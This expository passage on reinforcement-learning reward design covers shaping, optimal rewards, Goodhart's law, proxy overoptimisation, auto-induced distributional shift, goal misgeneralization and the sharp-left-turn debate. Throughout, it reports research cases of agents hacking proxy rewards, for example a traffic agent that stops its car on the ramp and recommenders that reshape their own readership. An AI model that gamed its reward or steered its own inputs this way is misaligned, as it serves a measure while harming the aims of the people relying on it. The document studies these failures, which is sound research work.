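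When shaping rewards express advice about actions, they need a further correction. If the potential depends on the action as well as the state, shaping lowers each action's value by that action's potential. Suppose turning left is worth 5 and turning right 4, and the designer recommends left by giving it a potential of 2 and right a potential of 0. The shaped values are 3 and 4, so the agent turns right. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent must add each action's potential back to its shaped value when choosing an action.

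Such corrections have proved easy to get wrong. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method in 2015 for converting any reward into a potential over states, actions and time. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the best policy. Their alternative gradually reduces the extra reward to zero by the end of training.

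The 2025 paper proposes a correction for bonuses that encourage exploration. It uses the learner's current value estimates to stop a worse action from looking as good as the best one. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with rare rewards, this correction kept the benefit of the bonuses, while earlier potential-based corrections did no better than training without bonuses. The guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged assumes that training settles on stable policies.

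### What a learner does before it finds the best policy

Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the best policies stay the same. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which proposes taking shaping rewards from a language model, notes that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow and steer exploration away from useful parts of the environment.

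Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain this. Suppose a simple learner stores an estimated value for each action in each state, all starting at zero. Giving it potential-based rewards has the same effect on its learning as leaving the rewards alone and starting each estimate at the potential of its state. If the learner usually takes the action that looks best and otherwise picks at random, it also behaves identically in both cases. The potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, which the learner then has to correct through experience.

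The ideal potential for each state is the highest return available from it. With that potential, the best return left to learn is zero in every state. Ng and colleagues approximated it in a grid world where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80 percent of the time and is random otherwise. Klassen describes one of their potentials as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a state 8 steps away had a potential of −10.

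An environment shift can make such a guess misleading. Suppose someone builds a wall in front of the goal, so that a square one step away is now 40 steps away by the shortest route. Its potential is still −1.25, but its value is now about −50. A relearning agent will at first head for the wall, and it has to unlearn its attraction to every square on the near side. With enough training it can still find the way round. If the designer stops training before then, the agent may keep going to the wall, even though going round is now the best policy with or without the shaping reward.

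Learners that use neural networks depart further from the theory. Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko found in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that adding a constant to the potential can noticeably improve learning. In theory, the constant only shifts every policy's return by the same amount. But at a discount factor of 0.99, adding 10 to the potential lowers the reward for every step before the last by 0.1, and a network's training can be sensitive to such changes.

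A network also has to act in states it has never visited. Two agents, one trained with shaping and one without, might choose the same best action everywhere in training and still behave differently in an unfamiliar room. The theorem ranks policies by their returns in a given task, so it can't be used to predict which of the policies that do equally well in training an agent will learn.

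## Choosing rewards for learners with limited ability

A designer can sometimes get better results from an agent with limited ability by rewarding something other than what the designer wants. The agent may run out of time to learn the best policy, or it may lack the foresight or sensors to carry it out. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives the example of a chess program. The designer cares only about winning, but a program learns slowly from one reward per game, so it may help to reward it for taking the opponent's queen as well. Unlike potential-based shaping, such a reward can change which policy is best, but keeping the best policy unchanged is little help to an agent that will never find it.

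### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguished the reward an agent learns from and its fitness, a separate score for how well its life went. Their optimal reward problem is to find the reward function whose learner achieves the highest average fitness across a range of environments:

r* = argmax over r in R of E[F(h)]

Here R is the set of candidate reward functions, h is the history of everything the agent observes and does in its life, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The average is over environments, drawn from a fixed probability distribution, and over the chance events of each life. Singh and colleagues had animals in mind, with fitness standing for reproductive success. Sorg applied the same definition to a designer, replacing fitness with the designer's own objective.

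The search for r* works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate reward function, a learning rate and a rate of random exploration.
2. Draw an environment at random and place a new, untrained agent in it.
3. Let the agent learn from the candidate reward for its whole life.
4. Calculate the fitness of the resulting history. This number plays no part in the agent's learning.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 in many environments and average the results.
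6. Try other learning and exploration rates, and keep the highest average as the candidate's score.
7. Score every other candidate in the same way and choose the best.

If the candidates include fitness itself as a reward, the reward the search selects does at least as well as fitness in the environments used in the search, apart from sampling error. There is no such guarantee for other environments.

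### The Hungry-Thirsty experiment

Singh and colleagues tried this on a 6 × 6 grid divided by barriers into four connected rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another. Their positions vary between environments but stay the same during an agent's life. Eating relieves hunger for one step. After the agent drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step, and a thirsty agent cannot eat. Fitness rises by 1 for every step on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking raises fitness only by allowing the agent to eat.

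The agents used Q-learning, which learns an estimated return for each action in each state. They knew their position, but the candidate rewards depended only on hunger and thirst, so each candidate consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 of them over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Even one lifetime per candidate would take 243 million steps. This was the best reward they found:

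| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Many candidate rewards produced more fitness than any reward that distinguished only between hungry and not hungry, and all of them gave a hungry agent less reward when it was also thirsty. With this penalty, drinking raises a hungry agent's reward immediately, so the agent learns sooner where the water is and that drinking is useful. Otherwise, it has to discover that drinking on one side of the grid lets it eat on the other.

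The thirst penalty worked best at 0.04 per step, the difference between the two numbers in the top row. A drink prevents thirst for about ten steps on average, so it saves the agent roughly 0.4 in penalties, while a meal raises its reward by 0.51. When the penalty was much larger, agents stayed near the water and ate too little.

Rewards that gave a positive value for being fed and zero otherwise did very badly. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because the agent's estimates start near zero. A small negative reward for hunger makes each action the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, which encourages exploration. But the best reward based on fitness alone could also use negative numbers, so this does not explain why penalising thirst helped.

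In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) used genetic programming, which mutates and recombines small computer programs, to search for rewards on the same problem. With only hunger and thirst as inputs, the search found a better reward than the earlier one, which had tested only a fixed list of values. Adding irrelevant random inputs slowed the search only slightly.

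### The agent's limits explain the gap

Given enough time, Q-learning would find the fittest policy from a reward for fitness alone. The thirst penalty helped because the agents' lives were short. Sorg made the general point that, for an agent with no limits, no reward works better than the designer's own objective.

Sorg tested this with an agent that looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. The agent could see the worm but could plan only a set number of steps ahead, and 8 steps were enough to reach a worm from anywhere. Sorg added a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently in its current situation. The bonus improved results when the agent planned 1 to 7 steps ahead, in some cases by as much as planning two steps further would have. It did not help an agent that planned 8 or more steps ahead, or one that did no planning, which acted at random whatever its reward.

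The gap can be very large when an agent misunderstands its environment. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues hid the worm until the agent reached it. The agent planned as if its current observation contained everything relevant, so it expected food wherever it had eaten before and got stuck. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for eating ate about 1 worm, an agent that moved at random ate 60, and one that also received the bonus ate 409. Potential-based shaping would not have solved this, because it would have preserved the policy that got stuck. In longer runs by Sorg, the agent with the bonus ate about 65 percent as many worms as one that kept track of which corridors it had checked.

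### Evolving and writing rewards

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) replaces the explicit search with a simulated population. Each creature inherits its parent's reward weights for food and movement, with random changes, and learns its behaviour from scratch. Creatures with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die.

After 300 to 400 generations, the reward for food was almost always positive. Movement uses energy, but its reward became strongly positive in two of the five runs and slightly negative in the other three. When the food supply kept moving from corner to corner, the movement reward was mostly negative in all five. In a world that also contained poisonous food, most runs produced a positive reward for eating poison. Selection reliably shaped only the reward that mattered most for survival, so other parts of an evolved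 reward may be poor. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), simulated prey generally evolved a fear of predators but not of stationary pits.

Engineers also use language models to write candidate rewards. In *RF-Agent* (2026), a model adds or removes parts of a reward function, changes their weights or combines earlier attempts, and the system tests each result by training a policy on it. The model in *R²E* (2026) merges the two best rewards found so far. *Habitats* (2026) evolves a population of reward programs but keeps the environment's dynamics fixed, so a reward's survival is not evidence that it would work under different dynamics.

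### A good reward in the wrong environment

Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment shows that a small change in circumstances can reverse which reward is best. An agent can eat worms in one corner, each worth 0.04 to the designer, or carry a worm to another corner and use it to catch a fish worth 1. The agent learns to eat worms easily but needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

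For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward made worms attractive and penalised eating fish, because the agent could learn to fish but would not have time to benefit. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward did the opposite. An agent whose reward matched the designer's preferences did not switch to fishing until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

Suppose a designer chooses a reward suited to a lifetime of 25,000 steps, but the agent lives for 50,000. Because its reward counts fish as a loss, further learning only makes the agent better at avoiding them. A rough calculation from Sorg's figures puts its lifetime total at about 2,000, compared with about 2,800 for an agent given the reward suited to 26,000 steps.

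A search for rewards can prepare an agent for a change if the lifetimes it scores include that change. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward favoured opening boxes over other things a hungry agent could do, so agents practised on empty boxes and could eat as soon as food appeared. Agents given the best reward based only on eating had to learn after the change that boxes contained food. But the search had scored only lives in which food arrived, and the practice would have been wasted if the food had never arrived.

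Rewards can also transfer when they address a weakness that hurts the agent in several environments. Sorg tested an agent whose model of the world was wrong in one respect. In the Dark Room, the agent could not tell two positions apart. In Windy World, its model did not account for how a fan's direction depended on where the food was. He combined a reward for eating, a penalty for entering situations the model predicted badly, and a small bonus for trying unfamiliar actions. The table gives the average number of worms eaten per step.

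| Reward | In the Dark Room | In Windy World |
|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 0.014 | 0.034 |
| Best found for the Dark Room | 0.090 | 0.078 |
| Best found for Windy World | 0.090 | 0.081 |

Each reward worked nearly as well in the other environment as the reward chosen for that environment. The penalty depended on the agent's prediction errors rather than on a particular place, so it still applied when the source of the errors changed. But both environments had a way around the difficult spot. If the only route to food had passed through that spot, the same penalty could have kept the agent from eating.

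### The taste for sugar

The standard biological example of such a mismatch is the human taste for sugar. When sweet food was scarce, enjoying it led people to energy they needed, even though they knew nothing about calories. Where sugar is cheap, the same taste leads many people to eat too much of it. People keep learning throughout their lives, but some of what they learn is where to find more sweet food. The taste itself changes over many generations, much more slowly than the food supply has.

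The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, explain why evolution would produce such tastes. If people fully understood how the world works, a desire to have as many descendants as possible would work best. Since they don't, it helps to make intermediate steps such as eating rewarding in themselves. The thirst penalty worked for the same reason. The sugar example is weaker evidence of lost fitness than the experiments, because the damage too much sugar does to health often comes late in life and its effect on the number of descendants is less clear.

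### Is evolution evidence about AI?

Some writers on AI safety expect a "sharp left turn" in AI, by analogy with human evolution. Evolution slowly produced brains that learn much faster than evolution works, and human abilities then grew rapidly while people pursued aims other than genetic fitness. These writers think training, which adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, might similarly produce a system that improves itself faster than training can correct it. Its abilities would then carry over to new situations without its good behaviour.

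Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human case had causes specific to evolution. Each generation of animals goes through billions of steps of learning, but almost all of it is lost when they die, leaving only a slight change in inherited traits. Human progress became much faster once culture could pass on what people had learned. AI training already keeps what it learns in the network's weights, so it has no comparable loss to overcome. Pope argues that to reproduce the human case, a developer would have to build a second learner inside the first, leave human aims out of its objective, give it vastly more optimisation power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

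Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that an event can still be evidence after someone has explained its mechanism. He argues that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. Pope answers that a comparison is informative only if similar causes operate in both cases. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether AI has anything like culture. Defenders of the analogy with evolution point to AI systems that contribute to AI research or seek out new training data, which could let each generation of systems build on the last.

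In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell accepts the comparison but draws the opposite lesson. He argues that evolution succeeded by its own measure, since humans have become extremely numerous. A taste for sugar has not prevented that. But this measures success only up to now, and the Fish-or-Bait agent with the shorter-lived reward was also ahead until about step 26,000.

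The reward experiments support only part of the case for the analogy. They show that an agent can become skilled at pursuing a reward that no longer serves the designer, but none of them involved a sudden leap in ability. They also use an outer search to choose the reward for an inner learner that starts afresh each time, whereas ordinary AI training directly adjusts a policy using a reward the designer has chosen. Ordinary training can still produce goals that differ from that reward, but that is a separate question from whether the reward was well chosen. Evolution more closely resembles automated reward search, although the two still differ. In *Habitats*, each new reward program starts with an untrained policy, much as an animal is born without its parents' experience, but surviving programs keep their trained policies.

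## When the reward stops tracking the aim

A reward search can safely reward something other than the aim, because it scores every candidate reward against the aim itself. Most principals can't test rewards this way, so they reward a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the aim, and rely on the two moving together. For example, universities reward students for good grades, while society hopes that they will learn, and some students respond by cheating.

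Kerr called this "the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, traces similar observations about public policy to Goodhart and Campbell. Strathern, writing about checks on teaching quality at British universities, said that a measure stops being a good one when people turn it into a target. This is the best-known form of the idea, now called Goodhart's law. Hadfield-Menell uses the term overoptimization for behaviour that scores well on the stated objective but badly on the true one. One example is overfitting, in which a classifier learns the noise in its training data and then does poorly on new data.

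Taken literally, Goodhart's law is too strong, since some measures remain useful as targets. Economists and computer scientists have worked out more precisely which proxies fail and how much optimisation it takes to make them fail.

### Two tasks and one measure

In 1991, Holmström and Milgrom analysed an agent that divides its effort between tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* recounts their example of a teacher. A bonus for test scores can lead the teacher to neglect teaching creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure, so a fixed salary may be better.

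A simplified version of their model, which leaves out risk, shows when this happens. The teacher puts effort e₁ into test preparation and e₂ into creative work. The school pays b for each unit of e₁. It cannot measure e₂, but the teacher enjoys creative work and gets a satisfaction of m from each unit. The effort costs the teacher

½e₁² + ½e₂² + k·e₁e₂

where k, between 0 and 1, is how much effort on one task makes the other more tiring. The teacher adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it brings in, so e₁ + k·e₂ = b and e₂ + k·e₁ = m. Solving these gives

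e₁ = (b − km)/(1 − k²) and e₂ = (m − kb)/(1 − k²)

A larger bonus therefore raises test preparation and lowers creative work by k times that increase. In the table, k is 0.5, m is 1, and a unit of either effort is worth 2 to the school. The net value is the effort's value to the school plus the teacher's satisfaction, minus the cost of the effort, which the school has to cover through the salary.

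| Bonus | Test preparation | Creative work | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If test preparation is worth v₁ to the school and creative work is worth v₂, the best bonus is v₁ − k·v₂, which here is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. A school that considered only test preparation would pay the full 2, and creative work would stop.

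The right bonus also depends on things the school doesn't measure. If creative work becomes worth 3 per unit while the tests stay the same, the best bonus falls to 0.5. At that level the teacher does no test preparation, so the school might as well pay a fixed salary.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* applies the lesson to self-driving cars. Engineers can easily reward a car for arriving quickly, but not for making room for other drivers. They may have to weaken the reward for speed to keep it from outweighing the less reliable reward for cooperation.

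### What the reward leaves out

The school knows that creative work matters, but a contract can also be incomplete because its author didn't think of something important. In another example from *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. Then someone puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase, because the law and social norms add terms that nobody wrote into it. The worker might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed.

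Economists suggest one remedy, which is to "sell the firm to the agent" so that the agent earns whatever the business earns. For a system that tags photographs on a social network, this could mean adding rewards for the network's size and penalties for bad publicity. Offensive tags would then lower the system's reward even without a rule against them. But this only broadens the proxy, which may still leave something out.

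*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when an agent keeps optimising a proxy reward that includes only some of the attributes of the world its principal cares about. Limited resources force trade-offs between these attributes. In the paper's example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The principal's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality because diversity and well-being are hard to measure.

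Suppose the system starts with diversity and well-being at 7 and the other two at 1, and no attribute can fall below zero. If it treats the attributes in each pair equally, it passes through these points:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

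The proxy works well at first, but after the second row the principal loses more than it gains. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers utility by 1.86.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually does this kind of harm under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute outside the proxy must be able to fall low enough. Formally, the first condition requires that, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. This holds, for example, when the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and each adds less and less utility for the resources it takes. If an omitted attribute can fall without limit, so can the principal's utility, whatever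 optimisation method the agent uses.

### Changed surroundings and rare states

In the recommendation example, the agent's own actions led to a state where the proxy no longer reflected what the principal cared about most, even though neither the environment nor the proxy had changed. Other proxies fail because the surroundings change, as the warehouse toll did when staff moved the pots. Collecting new data and recalculating the payment can fix this second kind of failure.

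New data helps less when optimising a proxy selects for its errors. Suppose a designer tests a set of policies and picks the one with the highest score. The policies' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each policy's score equals its true value, except that one policy in a thousand fools a sensor and gets a large extra score of random size.

| Policies tested | Chance that at least one fools the sensor | Average true value of the chosen policy |
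|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | About 0 |

A moderate search improves the result, but a search of 10,000 policies does no better than choosing at random. Yet the score is exactly right for 99.9 percent of policies, so a spot check of a few dozen would probably find nothing wrong.

The effect of optimising a proxy depends on whether extreme scores come more often from extreme quality or extreme error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three outcomes. If the true goal has a heavier tail than the error, meaning that very large values are more common, optimising the proxy keeps helping. If the error's tail is heavier relative to the goal's, further optimisation becomes useless. If it is heavier still, further optimisation lowers the expected value of the goal, as it does in the table beyond 100 policies.

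A learning agent can arrive at such errors even if no one has listed its policies. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high proxy reward accompanies genuine quality early in training, but the proxy breaks down when the agent produces outputs unlike those the proxy was based on. Superficial features then dominate the score. The agent raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, which researchers call reward hacking. This also happens with the learned reward models used to train language models.

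### Agents that change their own inputs

An agent can also alter the situations it will face. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies shifts that a learning system causes through its own behaviour. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. But a news recommender built to predict clicks can raise its accuracy either by learning more about its readers or by driving away or changing the readers who are hard to predict.

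Designers often assume that a system trained to do well at the current moment will not try to influence its future inputs. Krueger and colleagues built two small tests of this assumption. In the simpler one, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers with a mean of zero and is scored by squared error, so the best prediction is zero for both. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes all randomness from the other on the next round. This adds a little over 0.25 to the expected error now but makes the next round easier, and a system fails the test if it learns to do it.

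The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. It earns these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The designers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it shows the agent is sacrificing its present reward to improve its future situation.

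Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning the settings of a learning algorithm. It trains many learners at once, and at regular intervals it replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The learners often failed when the population was large, and shorter intervals also made failure more likely.

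The failures occurred even when the interval was a single step, so a longer planning horizon cannot fully explain them. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection responds to a correlation. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous round too, so it tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector earns −0.5. The method compares these scores and copies the cooperator. Q-learning without a population failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, even with a discount factor of zero. Like the population method, it averages rewards without accounting for how the previous move affected them.

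They also simulated a news recommender in which each type of reader has its own interests and loyalty to the site. Putting an article at the top makes the reader more interested in its topic, and the reader's loyalty rises or falls depending on how interesting the article was. The recommender trained only to predict clicks. With a population of 20 learners and an interval of 10 steps, accuracy rose faster than under ordinary training, but readers' interests also changed faster and changed more overall. Within a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained.

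This simulation had changes in readership built in, so the experiment measures only how much the training method added. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training caused more change above about 60 percent accuracy and less below it. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the opportunity.

The proposed remedy is to rotate learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefits of one learner's sacrifice go to another. In the small tests, this made the agents behave close to the way they do under ordinary training, although with 10 learners and one-step intervals they still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Rotation did not work well in the news simulation.

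In all of these experiments, the measure of performance stayed the same and only the training method changed. A principal monitoring the recommender's accuracy would have seen only improvement, and retraining on recent clicks would have fitted the recommender more closely to the readers who remained.

### Paying for the means

Some proxies fail because they reward a step towards the aim as if it were the aim. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, gives a three-state example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025). We can describe the example as a delivery business. The agent waits for an order, which arrives with probability ε on each step, and receives no reward while waiting. It then loads the van, for a reward of −1, and makes the delivery, for a reward of M, before going back to waiting. It can also stay in the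 loading bay indefinitely, for a reward of −1 per step.

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15. A full cycle takes 17 steps on average, with 15 for waiting and one each for loading and delivery. It earns 20 − 1 = 19, or 1.12 per step.

Now suppose the designer wants to encourage loading and gives it a reward of ρ instead of the cost of 1. An agent that stays in the loading bay earns ρ per step. One that completes deliveries earns (ρ + 20)/17. Staying is better when 16ρ is greater than 20, so the agent's behaviour flips at ρ = 1.25. Marklund and colleagues derive the general condition, which for this reward is

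ρ > εM/(1 + ε)

Above the threshold, the agent stops delivering and the principal loses 1 per step, which is the worst possible result. Van Roy illustrates this with a loading reward of M/20. When M is 20, the reward is 1, which is harmless if ε is 1/15 because it changes the agent's behaviour only when ε is below 1/19.

A harmless bonus can therefore become harmful when the environment changes. In the table, the loading reward stays at 1 while orders become rarer.

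| Chance of an order per step | Threshold for the loading reward | Agent's reward per step for staying | For delivering | True result per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/15 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| 1/19 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 or −1 |
| 1/30 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.66 | −1 |

In the middle row, the agent is indifferent between delivering and staying in the loading bay, but the true result is 0.90 per step if it delivers and −1 if it stays. In the last row, delivering would still earn the principal 0.59 per step, but an agent that relearns will stay in the loading bay.

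Potential-based shaping would avoid this, because the agent would earn nothing extra by staying in the bay. The problem arises when the agent is rewarded simply for being in a state. Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment prone to it. The agent can reach the truly rewarding states only rarely, and it can stay in or keep returning to states that lead to large rewards but give little reward themselves.

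Designers can make this mistake by accident when they learn a reward from people's choices. Skalse and colleagues' results on comparisons assumed that people judge a run by the rewards it contains. But someone who watches the agent load a van may approve because a delivery will follow. Marklund and colleagues modelled people who count expected future reward in this way, and a learning method that assumes they don't. If people compare single moves and the data are unlimited, the learned reward for a state equals its full future value. In the delivery example, loading would get 16.8 and delivery 18.9, relative to waiting. The agent would then stay in the bay whenever a delivery was worth more than about 1.08, which includes almost every delivery that covers the cost of loading. When M is 20, the agent would stay in the bay even if the reward put 13 percent of its weight on future value and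 the rest on true reward.

Marklund and colleagues proved these results only for the three-state example, but they point to a similar case in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a reward learned from people, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game, and the agent would have received no more reward.

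### Sudden failures in more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) measured how well proxy rewards track the true reward as agents become more capable. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks, trained neural networks of very different sizes on each reward, and scored the resulting policies on the true reward.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Effect of larger networks on the true reward |
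|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No harm |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Sudden drop |
| Epidemic policy | Gives health too little weight | No harm |
| Epidemic policy | Ignores political cost | Sudden drop |
| Riverraid, a video game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No harm |
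| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No harm |
| Blood glucose control | Uses medical risk instead of cost | Gradual drop |

In the traffic task that rewarded average speed, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because far more cars were already on the highway, but the stopped car never reached its destination and the average commute became longer. Tests on small networks would have given little warning of this.

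The proxy and the true reward usually had a strong positive correlation, even when larger networks did harm. Only the average-speed proxy had a negative correlation. Pairs with a very high correlation showed no reward hacking, but a moderately high correlation is not enough to show that a proxy is safe.

*Better Call Reward* (2026), which concerns models trained for legal reasoning, proposes monitoring the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window and treating a drift towards zero as a warning. It also defines a regret gap, which is how much more the proxy has risen since training began than the true reward's rise would predict, given their ratio early in training. If the proxy rises by 2 for every 1 of true reward during the first tenth of training, and has later risen by 10 while the true reward has risen by 3, the gap is 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. The gap can reveal a problem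 while both rewards are still rising. But both measures require the true reward, at least on a sample, and principals often use a proxy because they can't measure the true reward.

### Proxies that hold

Four of the nine proxies did no harm as networks grew. In Riverraid, larger networks that avoided shooting also flew better and survived longer, which earned them more points in the actual game. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also notes that the known mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce true performance. The effect depends on the measure, the choices available and the environment.

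However, a proxy reward that still works when optimization increases in one way may fail when it increases in another. For example, the Riverraid proxy that undervalued smooth movement kept working as networks grew, but training for more steps eventually lowered the true reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which an incomplete proxy is sure to help. The proxy must contain the attributes that currently bring the principal the most utility for the resources they use, and weight them as the principal would. The agent must not waste resources, meaning that it may lower an omitted attribute only when this helps it raise one in the proxy. It must also stay close enough to the starting point. Without the rule against waste, an agent could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

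In one recommendation example, revenue and engagement start out scarce, so a unit of resources spent on them brings seven times as much utility as a unit spent on diversity or well-being. The advantage disappears when all four attributes reach 5. Several proposals therefore limit how hard an agent optimises, as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes, and others keep it near a policy that people already trust. A principal that stopped the recommender at 5 would get the best result an incomplete proxy can give. But to know when to stop, it would have to measure diversity and well-being, which it left out of the proxy because they were hard to measure.

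## When the same rewards teach a different goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a reward that is correct in every case it meets during training. Suppose the packing table always stands at the east end of the warehouse, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching it. A robot that heads for the table and one that heads east earn the same reward on every trip. They behave differently only when staff move the table, which may happen after training has ended.

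Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralization means that an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one the designer meant the reward to teach. If the robot got stuck against a shelf after the move, its capability would have failed instead. Goal misgeneralization can do more harm, because the agent uses its skills to reach the wrong result. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a description of what the agent reliably does, so the agent need not represent any goal internally.

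### How training strengthens the wrong cue

Policy-gradient training makes actions more likely if they earned more reward than average. A neural network scores each action from its inputs, and training changes each input's weight in proportion to how strong that input was when the agent acted.

Suppose the robot chooses between east and west using two inputs. One is positive when the table is to the east and negative when it is to the west. The other comes from a bright window at the east end and never changes. The robot multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score z, and goes east with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both weights start at zero.

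In training, both inputs always favour east, so both weights grow. If the window input is twice as strong as the table input, its weight grows twice as fast, so the window input contributes four times as much to the score. The table shows three robots, each trained until its score reached 4.

| Table input | Window input | Score from table | Score from window | Goes east in training | Goes east after the table moves west |
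|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 98% | 8% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 98% | 92% |

All three robots earn the same reward in training. Their behaviour after the move depends on how strongly each input registers, which the designer may never have considered. Predicting which cue the agent will follow is much harder in larger networks. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that are easier to pick up than the intended one, because those goals rely on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback.

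More training in the same warehouse makes the third robot worse. At a score of 10, it would go east 99.8 percent of the time after the move. If it were still learning, it would recover slowly because it would hardly ever try going west. The average update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of going east. That product is 0.25 for an undecided robot and 0.0025 for this one, so this one would learn about a hundred times more slowly.

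### Plans judged by learned values

Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates the future reward from each situation. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes explains that an agent that plans ahead generally uses this estimate to judge its plans, because it receives the actual reward only after acting. Training brings the estimate close to the reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new ones.

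For example, the robot might add 0.2 to a destination's value if it has a table and 0.8 if it is next to the window. In training, the table is always next to the window, so the total of 1 is correct. After the move, the robot values the empty east end at 0.8 and the table in the west at 0.2, so it goes east and earns nothing. It will keep going east if it is frozen, but if it is still learning and corrects a tenth of the error each time, it will switch to the west after 14 trips.

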